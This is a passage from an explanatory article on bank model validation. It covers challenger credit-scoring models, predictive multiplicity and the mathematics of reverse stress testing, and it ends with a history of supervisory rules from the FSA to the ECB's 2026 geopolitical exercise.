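The bank then plans to lend to people whose payments would take 55% of their income. The logistic model estimates a 0.5% probability of default at 30% of income and multiplies the odds by 1.06 for each extra percentage point. Over 25 points the odds rise by a factor of 1.06^25, or about 4.3, which gives an estimate of 2.1%. The trees' training data included no one above 40%, so they put the new borrowers in the same group as people at 35% to 40% and estimate 0.8%. For 1,000 of these loans, the logistic model forecasts 21 defaults and the trees forecast 8.

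Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, because one model extends a curve past the end of the data and the other extends a flat line. The true rate might be 5%, if people who spend over half their income on debt have nothing left for a car repair. Averaging the two estimates to get about 1.5% would be no better. But the bank has learned, before making any loans, that its records can't support an estimate for these borrowers. It could buy data from a lender that has served them, or start with 50 loans instead of 1,000. If the challenger had been another logistic regression with slightly different inputs, both models might have estimated about 2%, and nobody would have noticed the problem.

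Models can even agree on every past case for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a credit-scoring study in which two models made identical predictions for everyone in the data, but gender influenced one model's decisions while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. If the bank moved into a market where men's and women's incomes differed from those in the old data, the two models' predictions could start to differ.

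### Do complex models predict default better?

Machine-learning challengers usually rank borrowers by risk better than logistic regression does. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that three methods that combine many decision trees consistently beat logistic regression. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, comparing 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Its main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.715, and CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, averaged 0.750. TabPFN-3 had the highest average, 0.764. Its developers trained it in advance on large collections of other tables, many of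 them artificial.

The winner, TabPFN-3, did worse on the overall level of risk. It underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. CatBoost overestimated it by an average of 1.27 points, while logistic regression came within 0.08 points. A lender that only wants to choose the safest applicants can accept such a bias, but the invented bank's capital requirement depends on the level. As Baesens and colleagues point out, banks often set the level in a separate calibration step, which could correct the bias, but a bank that compared only AUCs would not know the correction was needed.

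The advantage of complex models also depends on the data. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters from six datasets until they made up only 0.25% of borrowers, CatBoost's AUC fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression's 0.689. TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718. Mortgage portfolios with few defaults, like the invented bank's, are closer to this case than to the average dataset.

Lenders also have to wait for loan outcomes. In *PaMIR* (2026), Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues compared untuned versions of gradient boosting and logistic regression on 19 public datasets. With an ordinary random split, boosting led by 0.785 to 0.725. They then scored each application as it arrived, using a model trained only on loans whose outcomes were already known, and the lead shrank to 0.753 against 0.717. On three datasets, logistic regression overtook boosting. It was also slightly ahead on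 average when fewer than 300 outcomes were available. A simple model may therefore be the better challenger for a new product, even at a bank whose main models are complex.

Neither benchmark shows which model would perform best in a recession. Baesens and colleagues split each dataset into training and test portions, and Liashkov and colleagues shuffled the loans because most of their sources had no dates.

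A single bank may have too few defaults to confirm even an average advantage. The software paper *4Cast Lab* (2026) gives a simulated example with 250 loan applicants, 51 of them set aside for testing. The program tuned ten models and picked one, but could not distinguish it statistically from the other nine. The invented bank has 5,000 borrowers but only 25 defaults a year, so an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.057. Testing two models on the same borrowers makes the comparison more precise because their sampling errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference in AUC has a standard error of 0.036, about as large as CatBoost's average lead over logistic regression.

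### Equal accuracy, different borrowers

Two models can be equally accurate and still predict that different people will default. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) illustrates this with ten models and ten people. If each model is wrong about a different person, all ten are 90% accurate and no two make the same set of predictions. Portfolio totals don't show these differences, since two models can both forecast 25 defaults but for different borrowers.

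Marx, Calmon and Ustun named the problem in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) and proposed two measures of it. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a developer switched from the chosen model to another that is nearly as accurate. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one such model. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) gives their results for a dataset used to predict whether US defendants would be arrested again. Switching to a model 1% less accurate could change more than 17% of predictions, and 44% of predictions depended on the choice of model.

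Many models often perform about equally well on credit data, too. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) reported a "Rashomon ratio" for each of nine public credit datasets. The term normally means the share of candidate models that perform about as well as the best one. The ratio ranged from 0.45 to 1, and was 1 for four of the datasets.

However, a large number of good models doesn't necessarily mean much conflict. Discrepancy measures the worst case, in which someone has looked for the near-equal model that disagrees most. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that actual disagreement may be far milder, because it depends on how much the models' predictions overlap. More accurate models also have less room to disagree. Two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of yes-or-no predictions, compared with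 at most 2% for two that are 99% accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) likewise found that medical models with greater capacity conflicted less over individual patients because they were more accurate.

Lenders need probabilities more than yes-or-no predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) introduced the viable prediction range, which is the range of one person's risk estimates across models that perform almost equally well. Suppose one applicant's range is 0.4% to 0.6% and another's is 0.2% to 3%. The bank's chosen model might give both 0.5%, but the second estimate depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of model, so a loan officer should probably review that application by hand.

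Other researchers try to remove the conflicts. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested an algorithm called Reconcile, which revised conflicting models until their predictions were almost identical. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adjusts predictions toward the known outcomes of similar cases, with some trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Applicants may welcome this, since lending decisions would depend less on which model the bank happened to pick. But once two models make nearly the same predictions, neither can serve as a challenger to the other, so a bank that reconciles them should first record where they disagreed.

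## How does a reverse stress test search for failure?

A challenger model can show a bank which of its estimates are doubtful, but those may not be the ones that could ruin it. A reverse stress test starts with a given failure, such as a loss that uses up most of the bank's capital, and looks for scenarios that could cause it. There are many, but most are far-fetched, so researchers have defined the task as finding the most plausible scenario whose loss reaches the failure threshold.

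To solve this problem, an analyst needs a loss model, which estimates the loss in each scenario, and a probability distribution, which describes how plausible each scenario is. An error in either one can lead the search to the wrong scenario.

### Measuring plausibility

Suppose the invented mortgage bank worries about house prices and unemployment. Let x₁ be the fall in house prices over the next year and x₂ the rise in unemployment, both in standard deviations, with zero meaning no surprise. The two tend to move together, so a large fall in house prices is less surprising when unemployment jumps than when it drops. If they were unrelated, the analyst could measure how unusual a scenario is by its ordinary distance from zero, √(x₁² + x₂²), but that distance doesn't account for the link between them.

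The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this. For two such shocks with correlation r, the squared distance is (x₁² − 2rx₁x₂ + x₂²)/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.5, a scenario with both shocks at 2 has a distance of 2.31. If house prices and unemployment both fall by 2, the distance is 4, although each shock is as large as before. For any number of shocks, the squared distance is x′S⁻¹x, where x is the shocks written as a column, x′ is the same shocks written as a row, and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances. If the shocks follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the density is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance, so the most plausible scenario has the smallest distance.

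The common shortcut of shocking one variable and leaving the rest unchanged can make a scenario less plausible, as measured by this distance. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, compared several ways of handling the other variables and found that the most plausible is to set them to their expected values given the shock. If house prices fall by 3 standard deviations, and such falls have a correlation of 0.5 with rises in unemployment, the expected rise in unemployment is 1.5 standard deviations. That scenario has a distance of 3, compared with 3.46 if unemployment doesn't move, so it is more plausible, and it also does the bank more damage.

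### A worked example

Suppose each one-standard-deviation fall in house prices costs the bank $3 million and each one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment costs it $2 million. If house prices fall by x₁ standard deviations and unemployment rises by x₂, the loss in millions of dollars is 3x₁ + 2x₂. The bank counts a $10 million loss as failure. That loss would cut its capital from $15 million to $5 million and, if its risk-weighted assets stayed the same, its CET1 ratio from 7.7% to 2.6%.

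In general, let w be the column of sensitivities, here (3, 2), and L the threshold. The analyst wants to minimize x′S⁻¹x among scenarios with w′x ≥ L. The best scenario must lose exactly L. If it lost more, the analyst could shrink all the shocks slightly, which would make the scenario more plausible while the loss still reached L. At the best point, a contour of equal distance just touches the line w′x = L, so the gradient of the squared distance, 2S⁻¹x, must be a multiple of w. Multiplying by S shows that x = kSw for some number k, and putting this into w′x = L gives k = L/(w′Sw). Therefore

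x* = L S w / (w′Sw), at a distance of L / √(w′Sw).

With unit variances and a correlation of 0.5, Sw is (4, 3.5) and w′Sw is 19. The most plausible failure is 10 × (4, 3.5)/19, or about (2.11, 1.84), at a distance of 10/√19, or about 2.29. The standard deviation of the bank's loss is √19 million dollars, so a $10 million loss is about 2.29 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss at least that large is about 1.1%.

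Every scenario in the next table loses exactly $10 million.

| Scenario | House-price shock | Unemployment shock | Distance | Density relative to the most plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible | 2.11 | 1.84 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Equal shocks | 2 | 2 | 2.31 | 0.97 |
| House prices only | 3.33 | 0 | 3.85 | 0.008 |
| Unemployment only | 0 | 5 | 5.77 | 0.0000008 |

A bank that tested its variables one at a time would conclude that only very unlikely events could ruin it. The equal shocks are almost as plausible as the best scenario, so the figures 2.11 and 1.84 are only a rough guide to where the bank should look.

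Breuer and colleagues instead set a limit on implausibility and look for the worst loss within it. In this example, limiting the distance to 2.29 gives the same scenario and the same $10 million loss. This approach suits a bank with no particular failure threshold in mind, but the bank might easily survive the worst loss within the limit. In a paper for Germany's central bank, Mokinski (2017) lets the user choose the probability of a more severe scenario, then picks the most plausible scenario at that severity. Choosing 1% here would give a loss threshold of about $10.1 million.

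### How much depends on the distribution?

The 1.1% chance of losing $10 million depends heavily on the assumed correlation. It would be about 0.3% if the correlation were 0, and about 2.0% if the correlation were 0.9. The most plausible scenario changes much less, from (2.31, 1.54) to (2.02, 1.97). Correlations between markets often rise in a crisis, so a bank that estimates them from calm years will tend to find the right kind of scenario but underestimate its probability.

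Extreme market moves are also more common than a normal distribution implies. Analysts often use a Student-t distribution instead, which has fatter tails, especially when it has few "degrees of freedom". *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) reports estimates between 5 and 6 for stock and currency returns. With 5 degrees of freedom and the same variances, the invented bank's chance of losing $10 million rises only from 1.1% to 1.6%, but its chance of losing all $15 million of its capital rises more than tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.34%.

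Replacing the normal distribution with the fatter-tailed Student-t doesn't change which scenario is most plausible, as long as the matrix S stays fixed. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) prove this in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*. The result holds because plausibility falls as the Mahalanobis distance rises in both distributions. The choice of distribution affects only the scenario's probability, which is a good reason to trust the scenario more than the probability.

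Some probabilities also overstate the chance of the loss. Hurlin and colleagues score a scenario by the probability of any shock with at least as large a distance. In the worked example, the score is 7.2%, while the chance of losing $10 million is 1.1%. The score is higher because it includes equally unusual shocks in every direction, even booms in which the bank makes money. It also depends on the number of variables. Adding eight that are unrelated to the first two and have no effect on the bank would raise the score to 87% without changing the chance of the loss.

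Breuer and colleagues dealt with a related problem that arises when an analyst looks for the worst loss inside a region containing 95% of the probability. In the two-variable example, the worst loss is $10.7 million, but adding the eight irrelevant variables raises it to $18.7 million because the region has to reach farther out to contain 95%. The analyst can avoid this by limiting the distance instead of fixing the probability.

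### Several ways to fail

The formula for x* assumes that losses rise linearly with the shocks, but many losses don't. A rise in interest rates might ruin a bank by lowering the value of its bonds, and a fall might ruin it by reducing its income from lending. Suppose a rise of at least 2.5 standard deviations would ruin the bank, and so would a fall of at least 2.6. The rise is more likely, with a probability of about 0.6%. If the bank reported only the rise, it would miss the fall, which is nearly as likely at about 0.5%.

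A computer can also miss a failure scenario, because optimization programs usually start from a trial scenario and improve it step by step. A program that starts with rising rates may never try falling ones. Hurlin and colleagues recommend starting from many points and keeping other failures that are nearly as plausible as the most plausible one found. They then choose a short list, typically five to 12 scenarios, by starting with the most plausible and repeatedly adding the candidate farthest from those already on the list. This gives managers several different scenarios to discuss.

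Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, found that a real bank's currency portfolio could fail in more than one way. In daily exchange rates and portfolio values from August 2008 to June 2020, large losses sometimes came with rises in the Canadian and Australian exchange rates and sometimes with falls. Zhou and Nolde sorted the days into two groups, one of which fell mostly in two periods of economic trouble, December 2015 to February 2016 and March to June 2020.

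When they pooled all the days and used the method of Glasserman and colleagues, which averages past bad days, the estimated scenario fell between the two groups. According to their fitted loss model, the loss in that scenario was below the threshold. Averaging can cancel out opposite moves, as in the interest-rate example, where the average of a 2.5 rise and a 2.6 fall is almost no change, which would do the bank no harm.

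### Learning from a few bad days

To avoid assuming a particular distribution for the whole market, Glasserman and colleagues keep only the past days or months in which the portfolio lost at least the threshold amount, and average the market moves over those periods. That average is too extreme because it includes losses well beyond the threshold. For a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, they prove that multiplying the average by (ν − 1)/ν corrects this when the threshold is large. With 5 degrees of freedom, the factor is 0.8.

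They also use empirical likelihood to calculate a region of uncertainty around the average. They judge a candidate scenario by how unevenly they would have to weight the past bad days for the weighted average to equal it. The candidate is credible if nearly equal weights are enough, but not if almost all the weight has to go on one extreme day. The region can therefore be lopsided when the bad days are, which a normal distribution wouldn't allow.

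One reverse stress test used a portfolio with half its money in British pounds and the rest split evenly among the Australian dollar, euro, yen and Swiss franc. It used monthly returns against the US dollar from February 2000 to December 2011 and set the threshold at the worst 5% of losses. In the most likely loss scenario, the pound fell by 4.4%, the Australian dollar by 5.6%, the euro by 4.1% and the franc by 4.0%, while the yen rose by 1.0%. The portfolio would lose about 3.8%. In the data, the yen had tended to rise when the pound fell most. An analyst inventing a bad month by hand would probably have made all five currencies fall, since the portfolio held all five.

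The estimate rests on only about seven months of data, which is 5% of 143. In simulations by Glasserman and colleagues with five market variables and 10 extreme observations, regions that should have contained the true scenario 95% of the time did so only 25% to 31% of the time. With 50 observations the figure was 84% to 89%, and with 500 it was about 95%. They also noted a wide range of outcomes for the yen and advised looking at other scenarios. Their method can't directly handle a loss larger than any in the data, which is often the loss a bank most wants to study.

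Zhou and Nolde tried to get around this by fitting a model to ordinary days as well as bad ones. A copula describes how variables move together, separately from how each one behaves. A vine copula builds the joint distribution of many variables from pairs, so the analyst can use a different kind of dependence for each pair. The fitted model can estimate scenarios beyond the worst day on record.

Zhou and Nolde compared the two methods on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. Even in a test that satisfied all of Glasserman and colleagues' assumptions, the vine method's average error was less than a third of the other method's, probably because it used all 3,000 observations in each sample instead of only the worst 30 or so. In a test modeled on a bank's four-currency portfolio, the error was about a seventh as large, but they generated those data from a vine copula, which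 gave their method an advantage. The greater precision comes from assuming that the pattern on ordinary days is a guide to the worst ones, which may be false in a crisis.

In the test that suited Glasserman and colleagues' method, about half the scenarios from that method and from the two better vine methods produced losses slightly below the threshold. This is expected of an unbiased estimate, but it means a bank should run a scenario through its full loss model before concluding that it would cause failure.

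Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, simulate how whole markets might behave over several weeks of stress. They start from a fall in one asset rather than a loss on the whole portfolio, so a bank would still have to work out which fall could ruin it. Using five years of daily data, they imposed an 11% fall in European government bonds over 58 trading days. European shares rose by 12% in the median simulation, fell by at least 22% in the worst 5% of simulations, and rose by at least 49% in the best 5%.

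Such a simulation may not reveal much about a crisis. The method converts the 11% fall into equal daily falls of only 0.2%. The versions that don't assume a normal distribution then search for past days with a fall of about that size, and bonds can lose 0.2% on an ordinary day. Sparviero and Viola suggest using weekly or monthly returns instead. They also found that a version that only reuses past days gave a much narrower range of outcomes because it kept drawing the same few observations, and a manager could easily mistake that shortage of data for certainty.

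### From portfolios to banks

These methods mostly define failure as a loss on traded assets, but many banks get into trouble through their loans. *A macroeconomic reverse stress test*, a 2018 paper by Grundke and Pliszka, searches for macroeconomic conditions that would lead to a severe outcome. According to Zhou and Nolde, it defines failure in terms of the economic capital requirement, the amount a bank calculates it needs to absorb very large losses. To keep the search manageable, Grundke and Pliszka use principal component analysis, which replaces many related variables with a few combinations that account for most of their movement.

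The discarded combinations may be the ones that matter to a particular bank. Suppose two interest rates have a correlation of 0.9 and equal variances. Their common movement accounts for 95% of the total variation, so an analyst might keep that and drop the gap between them. But a bank whose traders have bet $15 million on each standard deviation of difference between the rates has about a 7% chance of losing $10 million. In the simplified model the rates always move together, so the bank can't lose money on this bet.

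Hurlin and colleagues designed their framework for a bank's corporate loans. A scenario combines economic shocks with an index of geopolitical tension, such as one based on how often newspapers report wars and threats. The shocks raise each borrower's probability of default and the loss given default, and the framework calculates the resulting CET1 ratio. A downturn lowers this ratio both by reducing capital and by increasing risk-weighted assets. If the default probability of the invented bank's loans rose to 2% and the bank lost $5 million, it would have $10 million of capital left. Its risk-weighted assets would rise from $194.9 million to $488.5 million, so its ratio would be 2.0%, below the 4.5% minimum. If the calculation left out the rise in risk-weighted assets, the ratio would be 5.1%, and the bank would appear to meet the minimum.

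Hurlin and colleagues haven't yet applied the framework to a real bank. They wanted to match the European Central Bank's 2026 exercise, in which banks identify events that would reduce their CET1 ratios by at least 300 basis points, or 3 percentage points. But their formula cuts the starting ratio by 3% of itself, so a bank that starts at 15% would "fail" at 14.55% instead of 12%.

The framework also subtracts a high percentile of the losses possible within a scenario, rather than the average. If an analyst used the one-in-a-thousand level from the Basel formula, the invented bank would fail without any shock, since its loss at that level is already about $16.8 million. The plausibility of the scenario would then overstate the chance of failure, because the bank would fail only if its losses were also unusually high for that scenario.

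Losses can also spread from one bank to another. Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, searched for the smallest outside shocks that would make each of 44 large European banks lose a set share of its capital. In their model, when a bank loses capital, other banks' loans to it lose value in proportion, so those banks lose capital too. How far the losses spread depends on an amplification factor, which rises with the size of the banks' loans to each other relative to their capital.

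Suppose all the banks are alike, the target is a 10% loss of capital, and the outside shock stays constant for 10 rounds. If the amplification factor is 0.5, the shock must directly cost each bank about 5% of its capital. If the factor is 1.5, a shock of less than 0.1% is enough, because the losses grow in every round.

In the actual network, greater amplification also concentrated the smallest damaging shock in fewer banks. Grigat and Caccioli then increased the system's total capital by 5%. When the factor was above 1, giving more of the new capital to the banks where the shock was concentrated reduced losses more than raising every bank's capital by the same percentage. The ranking of banks was fairly stable, moving by an average of 0.8 places when Grigat and Caccioli randomly changed each bank's capital by up to 10%. But they knew only each bank's total lending and borrowing in 2015.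 An algorithm filled in who had lent to whom by connecting every bank to every other, while real networks have far fewer links. Their search also minimizes the size of the shocks without accounting for how likely they are.

### What the loss model leaves out

All these searches depend on a loss model. Zhou and Nolde took portfolio values from the bank's internal valuation model and had to estimate from past values how the portfolio responded to exchange rates. If the bank had mispriced its holdings in extreme conditions, their search would have included the same error.

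This can be serious. For example, the mortgage model's estimated default probability rises only from 0.5% to 0.7% when house prices fall by 30%. Suppose the bank uses it to find the smallest fall in house prices that would wipe out its $15 million of capital. If the bank loses 25% of each defaulted loan, 6% of borrowers would have to default, so the odds of default would have to rise by a factor of 12.7. Each one-point increase in the loan-to-value ratio multiplies the odds by only 1.01, so the ratio would have to rise by 255 percentage points. The typical house price would have to fall by 76%, from $250,000 to about $60,000.

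The bank would conclude that falling house prices could hardly ruin it. Yet in the ordinary stress test described earlier, a fall of only a quarter led 6% of borrowers to default and cost the bank $21 million. The search worked as specified, but the link between house prices and defaults was wrong, so a better optimizer or a fatter-tailed distribution would not have helped.

A validator can partly get around this by searching over the model's assumptions as well as its inputs. For example, for a 25% fall in house prices to wipe out the bank, each percentage point of loan-to-value would have to multiply the odds of default by about 1.10 instead of 1.01. The developers' data, which included no downturn, can't rule that out. The validator can then investigate that assumption, and could also repeat the search with a challenger model fitted to loans from a downturn.

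But this works only for assumptions that somebody has written into a model. The mortgage model has no variable for depositors withdrawing their money, so no combination of its inputs and coefficients will produce a bank run. Someone has to think of the run first and add it.

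## What have banks found by running reverse stress tests?

British supervisors pushed for reverse stress tests after September 2007, when depositors queued to empty their accounts at the mortgage bank Northern Rock. Supervisors have used the tests mostly to make senior managers think of events like that run, which a bank's existing models would never generate.

### Britain's rule

According to Brough (2017), in *Stress Testing*, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, had included reverse stress tests in a discussion paper in 2005, before the crisis, as a way to explore a firm's "point of failure". In 2008 it proposed making them compulsory. The trade article *FSA plans reverse stress tests* quotes the FSA's complaints that firms assumed disruptions would be short and that most had not seriously questioned their business models. Some managers had prepared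 only for moderate trouble because they expected public authorities to step in if things got worse.

The FSA defined failure as the point where the market loses confidence in a firm, so that others refuse to trade with it or give it capital. Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing* summarizes the FSA's warning that a firm may reach this point well before its regulatory capital runs out. For example, suppose lenders who supplied $300 million of the invented mortgage bank's funding all ask for their money back in the same week. The bank would have to sell about 1,500 mortgages within days. It could fail even though every borrower was still paying and its CET1 ratio was 7.7%.

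The FSA said it was not trying to prevent every failure. It wanted a troubled firm to last long enough for confidence to return, for the firm to shrink or find a buyer, or for the authorities to close it in an orderly way.

The final rules came in December 2009, and firms had 12 months to comply, Investment Executive reported at the time. The text is still in *Reverse stress testing*, part of the Prudential Regulation Authority's online rulebook. Banks, insurers and large investment firms had to test their business plans "to failure" and judge how likely the damaging events were. They had to act on any risk greater than they were willing to bear. Senior managers or the board had to approve the test at least once a year.

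The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) answered many questions from firms. A scenario counted only if the firm would still fail after using every rescue measure it already had. Managers would then know which measures were too weak and could strengthen them or prepare new ones. Firms could rank their scenarios by likelihood without giving probabilities, which is sensible because probabilities depend heavily on the assumed distribution. The FSA wanted firms to consider sudden events, such as the discovery of a large fraud, as well as slow declines over three to five years. A scenario could also involve a firm being so cautious that it lost too many customers to its competitors. The FSA expected boards to suggest events and challenge the results, not just sign them off.

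### Basel and the European Union

The Basel Committee published its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* in May 2009, between the FSA's proposal and its final rules. The committee gave a broader choice of starting points: a breach of required capital ratios, a shortage of cash, or insolvency. It hoped the tests would uncover hidden risks and show managers how different risks interact. For instance, a bank with large holdings of complex credit products could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, then checked whether its hedges would still work once buyers had disappeared and the firms that sold the hedges were in trouble.

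The committee thought reverse stress tests would be particularly useful for new products, assets that are hard to sell, and businesses where the usual models show an exceptionally good return for the risk. The last of these is a good place to look because a model that underestimates risk makes a business look better than it is. The invented bank's mortgages seem to earn the owners 22% only because the model puts defaults at 0.5%.

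In December 2009 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published draft guidelines for the European Union. CEBS described failure as an unviable business plan together with insolvency, which is narrower than the British FSA's definition. A bank that is solvent on paper but has lost its lenders would count as failed under the FSA's definition but might not under CEBS's. CEBS wanted banks to find the weaknesses in their business, and it accepted methods ranging from a discussion among managers to a calculation that works backward from insolvency.

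Bankers at a public hearing in March 2010 broadly supported reverse stress testing. But CEBS (2010) recorded a comment that many people would have called the crisis of 2008 and 2009 implausible before it happened. This is a serious problem for any reverse stress test, because the people running it have to discard far-fetched scenarios. The FSA told firms to submit only plausible ones, and a board following that instruction in 2006 could have discarded the scenario that was about to occur.

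CEBS issued its final guidelines in August 2010, but for some years they had little effect on reverse stress testing. Its successor, the European Banking Authority, reviewed how national supervisors applied the guidelines and reported that very few required reverse stress tests (EBA, 2013). Those that did often used them for recovery planning, which sets out how to save a bank already in trouble. The EBA's *Guidelines on stress testing* replaced the CEBS text in 2018. Britain kept its requirement to test business plans to failure, which appears in a 2023 version of the PRA's *Reverse stress testing*.

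### The 2026 exercise

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran its 2026 exercise as a reverse stress test. It asked each of 110 banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would cut its CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points. The ECB published the results on July 31 in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026).

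| Supervisor | Outcome the bank starts from | What managers should learn |
|---|---|---|
| FSA | The market loses confidence and the business plan fails | Where the business is weak, and which rescue measures need work |
| Basel Committee | A breached capital ratio, a shortage of cash or insolvency | Hidden risks and how they interact |
| CEBS | An unviable plan and insolvency | Fault lines in the business |
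| ECB | A fall of at least 3 points in the CET1 ratio | How geopolitical events could reduce capital and liquidity |

The ECB based its target, a fall of 300 basis points, on past crises. It found that over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall in years when a country's banking sector lost capital was about 225 to 250 basis points. The target is therefore somewhat worse than a typical bad year in a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

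Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but they could not assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved. The ECB reasoned that prudent managers should not count on an extraordinary rescue. The FSA had complained about the habit of counting on such rescues in 2008.

Military conflict, supply disruptions, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks were among the most common triggers in the banks' scenarios. Many banks chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between the United States and China, or tension in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter explicitly mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The scenarios included both ordinary recessions and weak economies with high inflation, and interest rates rose in some and fell in others. Most of the damage came from loan defaults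 or lower net interest income, the difference between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays for funding.

KPMG, a consultancy, noted that most banks had chosen their scenarios well before fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February, and that their focus on energy prices later looked prescient. The banks deserve some credit, but each could name up to five triggers, so it would have been surprising if none of the 110 had named the next conflict. They did less well on the consequences. The war also disrupted supplies of helium, urea (used in fertilizer) and synthetic polymers, and KPMG said few banks had the data to work out which of their borrowers would suffer.

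The ECB separately asked which operational problems the scenario could cause. Cyberattacks came first by a wide margin: 86 banks named them, and 57 of those called them the main disruption. Next were failures at outside service providers, which 44 banks named. But the ECB left these operational risks out of the 3-point target, so banks could meet it without estimating what a cyberattack on their own systems would cost. (Several of the 24 banks that didn't list cyberattacks had assumed attacks on outside infrastructure, and counted the effects mainly as loan losses.)

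### A safe bank or an insensitive model?

Some banks also needed much larger falls in output or property prices than others to lose 3 points, and the ECB compared these falls with the historical record. It wrote that if a bank needs a statistically implausible shock, its business may be low-risk or its models may not respond enough to the scenario. The invented bank's mortgage model responded too little, implying that house prices would have to fall 76% to wipe out the bank's capital.

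A supervisor can't tell from the reported shock alone which explanation is right. Suppose two banks each report that house prices would have to halve before they lost 3 points. At the first, borrowers owe 40% of the value of their homes, so after the fall they would owe 80% and could still sell and repay. At the second, borrowers owe 80% now and would owe 160% afterward. The first bank's answer is believable, but the second's almost certainly isn't. The supervisor could tell the two cases apart by looking at the loans or by running the same challenger model on both portfolios. The ECB did not publish how many banks belonged in each group.

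Some banks' simulations had no clear connection to the large portfolios most exposed to the events in the scenario. Others responded unusually strongly or weakly to changes in growth, unemployment or interest rates, or responded in the wrong direction, for example by showing a fall in expected loan losses. Some banks also assumed they would keep expanding their lending during the crisis, which would bring in extra interest to offset the losses. The ECB still judged that most banks had estimated the losses from their scenarios in an economically sensible way.

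### Liquidity that barely moved

Banks also had to estimate how their scenarios would affect their liquidity. The liquidity coverage ratio is the value of assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash, divided by the net cash it would expect to pay out over 30 days of stress. The minimum is 100%. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell from 186% to 163% over a year.

If a bank has $186 million of liquid assets and its expected outflows rise from $100 million to $114 million, its ratio of liquid assets to outflows falls from 186% to 163%. That is a mild reaction to a war or deep recession that has also taken 3 percentage points off the bank's capital ratio. Some banks may have had grounds to project such a small fall, since nervous depositors can move money toward large banks as well as away from them. But the ECB found that several banks had projected no meaningful stress, and that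 some showed little or no change in their foreign-currency liquidity. It concluded that many banks' stress tests do not properly capture how losses and withdrawals worsen each other.

The FSA's definition of failure was meant to expose this gap. A bank that starts its test from a loss of confidence has to consider withdrawals first, whereas a bank that starts from a capital ratio can reach that ratio through loan losses alone and treat liquidity as an extra question at the end.

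### Everyone sells at once

The ECB then asked what the banks would do if their scenarios came true. About 59% planned to suspend dividends or cut other payouts, 50% to reduce or stop new business, 40% to sell portfolios or other assets, and 22% to raise new capital. Where banks had estimated the effects, these measures would make up for a material share of the lost capital.

Most of the plans are reasonable for one bank acting alone, but the ECB objected that many banks would try the same things at once in a crisis. Asset sales show how harmful this could be. After a bad year, the invented bank described earlier has $10 million of capital, $488.5 million of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 2.0%. If it sells half its mortgages at full value for cash, its risk-weighted assets halve and the ratio rises to 4.1%. If buyers insist on a 1% discount, the bank loses $5 million on the sale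 and the ratio is back at 2.0%. At a 2% discount, it has no capital left. With 40% of large banks selling, a discount of that size is plausible.

Cutting dividends depends less on what other banks do, although the ECB warned that some banks had not thought through how investors would react. Reducing new business protects each bank's capital, but if half the large banks do it during a recession, companies that rely on new loans may default and add to the banks' losses.

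### How good was the design?

A 3-point fall in the capital ratio usually leaves a bank well short of failure. A bank that starts at 15% would end at 12%, far above the 7% that the Basel minimum and buffer add up to. Even the invented bank would fall from 7.7% to 4.7%, just above the 4.5% minimum. So the ECB used the backward search from reverse stress testing but didn't adopt the FSA's aim of finding what would destroy the business. Its common target, based on real crises, makes results easier to compare and harder for managers to dismiss as unrealistic. But the ECB learned less about the later stages of a crisis, when market panic may do more harm than the original losses. A 3-point fall doesn't have to come from large losses either, since higher estimates of default can produce most of it by raising risk-weighted assets.

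Banks chose their own scenarios and used their own models, which is the best way to learn about weaknesses that only insiders know. The variety of the scenarios suggests that this worked to some extent. Because the target loss was fixed, no bank could look safe by reporting a small one. But a bank could still look safe by choosing an extreme scenario, or avoid an embarrassing subject by choosing a scenario about a different war. The ECB had asked each bank for the most relevant scenario, not the most likely one, so the answers don't show how probable a 3-point loss is.

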